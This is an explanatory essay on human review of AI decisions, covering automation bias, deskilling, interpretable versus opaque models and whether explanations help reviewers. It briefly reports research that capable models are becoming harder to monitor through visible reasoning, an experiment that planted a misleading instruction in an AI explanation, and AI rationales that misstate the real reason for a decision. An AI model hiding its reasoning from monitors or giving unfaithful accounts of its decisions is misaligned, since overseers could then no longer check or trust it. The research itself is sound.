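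In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but 56% of the others, so many patients went without a drug that would have helped them. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

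In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. Doctors should have rated its effectiveness at zero, but they rated it at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Their choices about whom to treat had shaped what they saw. They treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 11 of the other 30, and about 16 and 8 of those treated patients, respectively, would have recovered. A doctor who remembers only recoveries after treatment will conclude that the drug works, and works better for the first group. To see that it has no effect, she would have to compare the treated patients with the untreated ones, who recovered just as often.

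Only the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings clearly comes from the AI, because people often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, and no group did the task without labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels might have been reasonable, because the participants knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker one of their ratings after 60 patients, when they had evidence of their own. In the first experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability had no significant effect on how they used the drug.

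### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Medical Economics reports that this algorithm aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts such as doctors. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that one bad recommendation may be enough to cause it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) therefore warned participants that the AI might occasionally miss images that look easy to people. Without the warning, they might have taken one such mistake as proof that the whole system was bad.

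*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. This makes agreement seem more reassuring than it is, because the same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI.

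The same people can both reject correct recommendations and accept wrong ones. In Schlicker and colleagues' first set of heart sounds, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants only 81%, so they must have overridden at least 9% of its correct recommendations. In the last set, they accepted 42% of its wrong ones. More scepticism would have helped them in the last set but hurt them in the first. A general change in their trust would not have fixed the problem, because they couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones well enough.

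*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people who distrust AI check it more strictly than they would check a colleague. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark, then asked what mark they would give.

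When teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, their own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the harsh one came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. The teachers therefore showed no aversion to the AI's marks, and deferred to the AI more than to a colleague when the mark was too harsh. Yet in a survey at the end of the experiment, they were, on balance, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students.

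The list showed teachers which answers were right, so the extra errors probably came from a reluctance to override the AI rather than a failure to see the problem. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, and gave these ratings after choosing a mark. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer most, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

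The effect of the label may be specific to this kind of task. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people changed their beliefs in similar ways whether the advice was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge worried that people who rely on a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026).

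Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had got used to such a system performed colonoscopies without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. If this was a real loss of skill, it happened to doctors who were already familiar with the procedure.

Sánchez thinks the result needs testing because the study only compared two periods. If the patients in the second period were younger or healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without becoming less skilled. The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention once they expected the AI to do the searching. If so, a few weeks without it might have restored their performance. A better study would randomly give AI to some doctors and not others for several months, then test them all without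 it.

Bihorac describes a trial with Chinese medical students which suggests that the effect depends on what the AI does. Some students could ask an AI for answers from the start, some used one that only prompted them to explain their reasoning, and some had no AI. A week after the researchers took the tools away, the students tried one difficult case. Of those who had used only the prompts, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had no AI. So even the students who could ask for answers did no worse than those who had worked alone. But one case is weak evidence, and students who are still learning have less skill to lose than the colonoscopy doctors did.

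If reviewers do lose skill, they will also find it harder to notice that a system is failing. In the earlier calculation, a doctor who was right 80% of the time disagreed with a working AI in 22% of cases, and with a failing AI, whose accuracy had dropped to 50%, in 50% of cases. If her accuracy falls to 70%, she will disagree with the working AI in 32% of cases, but still with the failing one in 50%. The rise in disagreement she needs to notice shrinks from 28 percentage points to 18, and she has more reason to think that the mistakes are hers.

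## Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

Supporters of explanation want reviewers to understand the AI's outputs, but accepting only models a person can follow may mean ruling out the most accurate one. Many people in machine learning assume this trade-off exists, and it does for images and text. For ordinary records, the loss of accuracy is usually small, and sometimes there is none.

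### What the restriction costs

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the trade-off precisely without having to define interpretability. Let H be the set of all models a developer would consider, and H_I the ones among them that people judge interpretable. Since H_I is part of H, its best model can't be better than the best in H:

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I.

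However, the developer rarely finds the best model in either set, because she has only a limited number of past cases to learn from. The error of the model she ends up with has two parts:

error = lowest error in the set + extra error from learning on limited data.

Allowing only interpretable models can raise the error of the best available model but never lower it. It often lowers the error added by choosing a model from limited data, because simple models have fewer ways to fit coincidences in the data. Interpretability reduces accuracy only if the increase is larger than the decrease.

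Suppose the best possible neural network would misjudge 10% of loan applicants and the best possible points score would misjudge 11%. A lender with only 500 past loans to train on might get a network that misjudges 14% and a points score that misjudges 12%, so the points score would be more accurate. With a million past loans, both models might come very close to their best, and the network would be more accurate by about one percentage point.

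### Many equally good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman's second point undermines his first, because if many models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple.

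Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this happens mainly when outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with the same recorded facts can turn out differently. Two loan applicants may have identical records, but one repays and the other loses her job and defaults. No model can predict from their records which one will repay, and a complex model may make worse predictions by fitting accidents in the past data. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), developers who see complex models do badly on new cases tend to switch to a simpler type, where a larger share of the possible models tend to be about as good as the best of that type.

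*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model on the same data before putting much work into finding a simple one. If they all perform about equally well, a simple model with similar accuracy may well exist.

This is not guaranteed, because the argument also assumes that simple models can closely imitate complex ones. Suppose a sedative and a stimulant are each dangerous alone but cancel each other out when a patient takes both. A formula that adds risk points for each drug will rate the combination as the most dangerous, even though it is safe. The developer can add a term for this pair, but if the outcome depends on hundreds of such combinations, the formula will no longer be simple. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, lose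 accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on complicated combinations of inputs. They still remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns), particularly when the dataset is small.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her best-known example is a set of three rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict that a defendant will be arrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On the Florida data, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk score from the Loomis case, even though COMPAS uses more than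 130 factors.

Matching COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can predict as well as the best complex model. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. To support the claim about complex models, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

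The example does show other advantages of a short model. Anybody can see that the rules treat young men differently from young women, and can object. Staff also have fewer chances to enter something wrongly. If they get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. And a judge who can read the model knows what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score accounts for the seriousness of the crime may not consider it herself.

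Interpretability can even make a model more accurate. Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that included dispatchers' notes and data on cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions. These changes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out.

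Rudin admits that good interpretable models take more work. A developer has to search for a model with few errors and few rules, which can be a very hard computational problem, and may need help from experts in the field. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a bad decision could mean years in prison for somebody. She suggests banning opaque models from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists, or at least making organisations report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. The second rule seems easier to enforce, and it would show what each organisation gains from an opaque model.

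### Results on tabular data

Reports of the most widely publicised comparison of transparent and opaque models conflict. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a transparent model could replace an opaque one without any loss of accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), also from the business school INSEAD, repeats the claim. But *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024), the thesis of the study's first author, reports a trade-off on 69% of the 90 datasets. The trade-off was small in most cases but very large in a few.

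The thesis is the better source because it reports the analysis itself, so transparent models did at least as well as opaque ones on about 31% of the datasets, not 70%. The articles may have reversed the figure or counted small losses of accuracy as no loss. They still sensibly advise trying a transparent model first and seeing how much accuracy an opaque one adds.

The size of the gap also depends on which models researchers include. Goethals used random forests, support vector machines and neural networks as opaque models, but not gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and generally do better than deep neural networks on tabular data. Including them might have widened the gap. The transparent models were small decision trees, short lists of rules and logistic regression, so newer interpretable methods might have narrowed the gap. In *A Comparative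 Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, were consistently among the most accurate at predicting numbers. The study did not include opaque models, but it shows that a developer who tries only an older interpretable model may overestimate how much accuracy they would lose by choosing an interpretable one.

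A small difference in overall accuracy can also hide a larger one in the cases that matter. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models for two public tasks. The first set predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. In both tasks, the most accurate opaque model beat the most accurate interpretable one by less than a percentage point.

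But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they needed the model to put the right ones at the top of its list. In the top quarter, 85% of the best opaque model's choices were correct, against 78% for the best interpretable one. The opaque model would therefore correctly pick 70 more houses for every 1,000 inspected. For the students, the best models of each type tied at 77%. An agency should measure the trade-off on the decision it will make, because the choice of model would have seemed hardly to matter in either case if judged by overall accuracy.

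### Interpretable models can still confuse people

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate, showed each person an interpretable model and an opaque one, and asked them to predict an output and name the most important input. People did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the question at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't.

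This doesn't show that opaque models are as easy to check. Participants spent only about nine or ten minutes on the survey. Those who saw an opaque model also got a list of its most important inputs, so they could learn what the model usually did without being able to trace why it reached a particular output. Some participants misunderstood the second task and named the most important input for one student or house instead of for the whole model. Still, the study is a good reason to test whether reviewers understand a model instead of assuming they will because it is a decision tree.

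Even experts can misread a model that looks simple. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that additive models can be "nonidentifiable", meaning that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. For example, if older applicants have nearly always worked longer, a lender's model can rely mostly on age or mostly on experience with almost no change in its predictions. A loan officer who reads the curves might conclude that age matters a lot, even though it has hardly any effect in another, equally accurate model.

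### Images and text

A loan record contains facts that mean something to a person, such as income and missed payments, but the brightness of one of the millions of pixels in a mammogram means almost nothing by itself. No short list of rules about pixels can recognise a tumour at different sizes, angles and positions, so simple models can't closely imitate complex ones here. Language is similar, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

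Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in both areas. She adds that these problems have much less noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. A complex model therefore has more real patterns to learn. Medical images are probably noisier, because an image may not be enough to tell whether a patient has a disease, but their pixels are no easier to turn into rules.

Developers can make some image models partly interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes neural networks that work by comparing a new image with earlier cases and are as accurate as networks without this restriction. A radiologist could look at the earlier tumour that the model matched to the new one and decide whether she agrees with the match. She still couldn't follow how the network measured the similarity, so it is much less interpretable than a points score.

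An opaque image model may also be less accurate than it seems. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some images to indicate the type of machine. That may have helped on images from the same hospitals, but it would be useless or harmful where hospitals used their machines differently.

### Explanations added afterwards

A post hoc explanation seems to avoid the trade-off. The hospital keeps its most accurate model and adds a heat map, which doesn't change the model's outputs or their accuracy. But the explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its output.

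Rudin illustrates the problem with a photograph of a Siberian husky. A heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" highlights much the same areas as a map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Heat maps often highlight edges, whatever the label. If developers show only the map for the correct label, the model seems to have recognised the dog for sensible reasons. A map can still reveal some errors. If it highlights the word "portable" on an X-ray, the location alone shows that something is wrong.

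An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reason for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to account for COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin objects that COMPAS might not use race at all, since race could help to predict the scores just because it is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. Her objection is about how the score is calculated, and a score that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups unequally.

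Rudin concludes that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be the same as the model and could replace it. This argument is convincing for an explanation meant to imitate the whole model, but too strong for one that makes a narrower claim. The counterfactual explanation about the loan applicant's debts, for example, is true even though it covers only part of the score.

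Narrow claims are also easier to test. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that one can change an input and run the model again without seeing how it works inside. In the earlier example, a language model's written rationale for refusing a loan was irregular income. The lender can make the income regular and see whether the recommendation changes, then restore it and change the postcode. If only the postcode makes a difference, the rationale was unfaithful. But somebody has to think of testing the postcode, and the test is harder with images. For example, testing whether a face recognition system depends on gender would require a second face that differed only in gender.

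The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer might be more trustworthy than a rationale written afterwards, but the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), found that models' ability to do this closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

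### When the reviewer prefers the decision she can defend

Accuracy can also fall after the model has produced its output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a person who must justify her decision may reject the best option for a worse one that is easier to defend. For example, a doctor might reject an AI's correct but surprising diagnosis because the usual diagnosis would be easier to explain to a court.

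In the earlier override formula, this raises f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Suppose an opaque model is right 90% of the time, and she catches none of its errors but rejects 5% of its correct outputs because she couldn't defend them. Final accuracy falls to 85.5%. If an interpretable model is right 89% of the time, and she still catches no errors but rejects 1% of its correct outputs, final accuracy is 88.1%, so the less accurate model would lead to better decisions.

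Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research in which having to explain a decision sometimes improved people's judgement and sometimes made it worse. They also note that US law doesn't make juries explain their verdicts, partly because public accountability could push jurors towards popular but legally wrong decisions. They don't measure how often people choose the more defensible option.

One remedy is to let the reviewer defend her decision with evidence of the system's overall results, for example that a diagnostic tool has reduced deaths. This would give the doctor less reason to avoid a surprising diagnosis, and London relies on the same kind of evidence to defend opaque but well-tested tools. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that such evidence can't settle who was to blame for a particular decision. It would also be little use to a loan applicant who wants to know whether the lender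 made a mistake in her case.

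## Do explanations help the reviewer?

Even a faithful explanation improves accuracy only if it helps the reviewer accept the AI's right outputs or reject its wrong ones. Supporters of explanation expect it to help because a wrong output will often come with a bad reason. For example, the AI might recommend denying a loan because of a missed payment that the loan officer knows was the bank's mistake.

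Critics suspect that almost any explanation makes an output more convincing. A reviewer may take a plausible reason as a sign that the recommendation is right, and check it less.

To find out which of these happens, researchers have to measure how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

| What the explanation does | Acceptance of right outputs | Acceptance of wrong outputs |
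| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposes errors | Same or higher | Lower |
| Makes every output more convincing | Higher | Higher |
| Makes the reviewer more sceptical of everything | Lower | Lower |

Final accuracy alone can be misleading because it can rise even when reviewers get no better at spotting errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes reviewers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any output, right or wrong. They gain 8 points of accuracy from accepting more right outputs and lose 2 from accepting more wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by 6 points.

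*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in earlier studies that found benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow this AI more often would have improved their results.

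### Earlier experiments

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer.

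People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if they only made the AI's answers more convincing. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers weakened this effect, probably because people could see the case against the AI's answer. But people did slightly worse overall with these highlights than with highlights for the AI's answer only.

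Buijsman blamed such failures on explanations that don't help people predict what the system will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides a counterexample. Its experiments, with 3,800 participants, varied how many inputs a model used and whether people could see how it worked. People who saw how a model with few inputs worked did get better at predicting its outputs.

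However, they were no better at following the model when this would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. So being able to predict what a model will do isn't enough to catch its errors. A better display might have avoided the overload, but Buijsman's argument then depends on explanations being easy to use as well as informative.

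Medical training doesn't solve the problem either. The 2023 US trial by Jabbour and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tested 457 clinicians. Biased AI advice made them less accurate, and explanations that marked parts of the image recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### Written explanations from language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart of input weights. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. For each of 20 decisions, everyone saw a short profile and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive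 explanation. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. Marusich and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which older kinds of explanation often brought no improvement over the AI's prediction alone. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. This effect was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. The extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

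Without explanations, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, this difference shrank, because acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits the accuracy figures. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people had accepted both right and wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy should have risen by 4 points. For accuracy to stay the same, acceptance of wrong predictions had to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. It is also possible that there was an effect on accuracy but it was too small for the experiment to detect.

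Some people are probably more easily persuaded than others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Among those who saw a written explanation and had initially disagreed with the AI, 77% of people with no experience of AI switched to its answer when it was right, and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. This analysis was also exploratory, and some of the groups were small.

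The same study raises doubts about whether people read explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. In all of these cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An explanation is therefore least likely to help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, because the reviewer has no reason to read it.

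### The same kind of support in different tasks

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations can help a great deal, but only in one of the two tasks they tested. The first task was a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

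A second study compared five groups of 20 students on ten puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students who saw the AI's answer were right more than twice as often as those who didn't, but no form of extra support made a significant difference. Students who saw a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

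The results were very different for LSAT questions. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
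| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. By the override formula, reviewers improve on an AI that is right 60% of the time only if their ratio is above 1.5. These students' ratio was about 4.4, compared with 0.7 for students who saw only the AI's answer.

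This is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments, but it comes from only 20 students. They corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 of 80 for students who saw only the answer. Even with the best explanations, then, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for corrected errors as for final accuracy. One of these may be a copying mistake, so the improvement in catching errors is less certain than the improvement in accuracy.

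The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, which had found no significant benefit from explaining LSAT answers. Here, the expert explanations helped much less than the language model's. So the failure of one kind of written explanation doesn't mean others will fail at the same task.

### Explaining an AI's unfairness

A reviewer may also want to know whether a system treats groups differently. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), 48 Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole, using profiles adapted from the Florida data on COMPAS. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers invented the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time, and generated the bias figures at random.

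Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, although people's decisions to deny parole were right more often when they saw the charts. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, which is not a significant difference. Because the recommendations were right half the time, the accuracy and agreement rates imply that people accepted about 68% of right recommendations and 49% of wrong ones without the charts, and about 66% and 47% with them. The charts did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which is unsurprising because the figures in them were random.

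The study's main claim is about fairness. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring which group was judged more accurately. The average difference was significantly smaller when participants had the charts than when they decided alone. The study also found similar improvements for sex and on several other measures of fairness.

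But a gap measured this way shrinks as people make more decisions, even if they have no bias. If someone decides four cases from each group and gets one more wrong in one group than in the other, the gap is 25 points. The last column below shows the average gap expected from people who are right 60% of the time for both groups.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance alone |
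| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the gap fell by 15.5 points and chance alone would produce 13 of them. The charts may still have made people fairer, but a convincing test would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

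### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account of why explanations so often fail. They think that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > effort of checking.

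An explanation reduces over-reliance on the AI if it makes the answer easy enough to check that checking is worthwhile. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

In five studies, a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one of them and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

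In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but following a highlighted path is quick. When the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, up, right", people over-relied on the AI as much as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

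People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents on average with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, checking would be worth at most half a cent even with the larger bonus. People therefore have less reason to read the explanations of a more accurate AI, unless its errors have serious consequences.

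This account fits several other results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were too easy for explanations to save effort, while the arguments for LSAT answers were too hard to follow. Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles resemble the mazes with written directions, because students had to match a text to a picture. For LSAT questions, students could compare the explanation with the wording of the question. They also rated the language model's explanations as clearer than the expert's, which may be why the model's explanations helped more.

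This argument risks being circular, since one can always say that an explanation failed because it was too hard to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring separately how much people value explanations. In their last study, people would give up more pay to get highlighted paths than written directions. Nobody measured this for the LSAT explanations, so it remains a guess that ease of checking made the difference there.

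The account explains Marusich and colleagues' results less well. It can explain why their explanations didn't improve accuracy, since reading them can't settle whether a student with a certain profile passed. But it doesn't explain why people became more willing to accept wrong predictions, which suggests that the explanations were also persuasive. Hard-to-read directions in the mazes did not have this effect, perhaps because a list of directions is less persuasive than a well-written argument.

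The mazes also differ from most professional decisions because their explanations were perfect, showing the whole route and leaving a visible sign of any error. A doctor can't follow a heat map on an X-ray to the right diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to explanations of this kind or to high-stakes decisions. The account probably applies best to work where an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, such as finding the clause in a long contract that forbids a payment. It gives much less reason to expect explanations to help with predictions about parole or loans, where the reviewer can check the facts of a case but can't know whether the person will reoffend or repay.

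### Recognising a bad algorithm without improving on it

Even a reviewer who understands what is wrong with an AI's advice may not know the right answer. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, asked people to estimate the number of dots in pictures that had between about 900 and 3,100. Participants made a first guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and then guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three small squares and scaled up the result, but it always chose squares near the edges, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were much too low.

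The researchers divided 1,263 people into four groups. One group got only the algorithm's estimate. A second also saw the squares and read how the algorithm used them, a third learned the true number after each picture, and a fourth got both kinds of help. People who saw the explanation moved further from the algorithm's estimate, so many had probably realised that something was wrong with it. But their guesses were no more accurate than those of people who got only the estimate, and may have been worse. People who learned the true numbers also relied less on the algorithm, but their guesses improved. The group with both kinds of help did about as well as the group that got only the estimate.

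One reason is that the biased algorithm was often more accurate than the participants. Among people who saw only the explanation, its estimate was closer to the truth than their average first guess on 13 of the 16 pictures. They were right to distrust it, but had no better estimate to use instead. They could have treated its estimate as a minimum and guessed higher, but there was no sign that they did. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) concludes that identifying bad advice and correcting it are separate skills.

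*Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, said that the explanation "remarkably decreases" people's performance. The 2025 version makes a weaker claim because part of the decline came from implausibly low guesses, including zero, which were more common among people who saw the explanation. Excluding guesses below 100 made the decline much smaller and only just statistically significant.

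The true numbers may have helped partly by giving people a starting point for their next guess, as well as by teaching them about the algorithm. Many reviewers, such as judges who jail defendants before trial, never learn the true outcome, and others learn it years later.

In a further test, Biermann and colleagues gave 302 people both the explanation and the true numbers, but spread the dots evenly in every other picture, which made the algorithm's estimates accurate for those pictures. People followed the algorithm more closely on those pictures than on the others, so they could learn when to trust it, although the test can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the true numbers. The explanation would have been more useful to somebody who could change the algorithm, because they could have noticed where the squares were and fixed the bias by moving some of them to the centre.

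## Who can explain a decision made jointly?

If a model is opaque and its post hoc explanations may be unfaithful, an organisation can still ask the person who signed the decision to explain it, and can follow up with more questions, which it can't do with a heat map. Some philosophers therefore think a human reviewer makes a black-box system explainable. But the reviewer's answers explain the decision only if the reasons given are the ones that produced it.

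*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which argues that the decision is right. A competent person who signs off on a decision can nearly always offer a justification, but she may not be able to explain the decision, because people often don't know what influenced them.

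The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did undergraduates'. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

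### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

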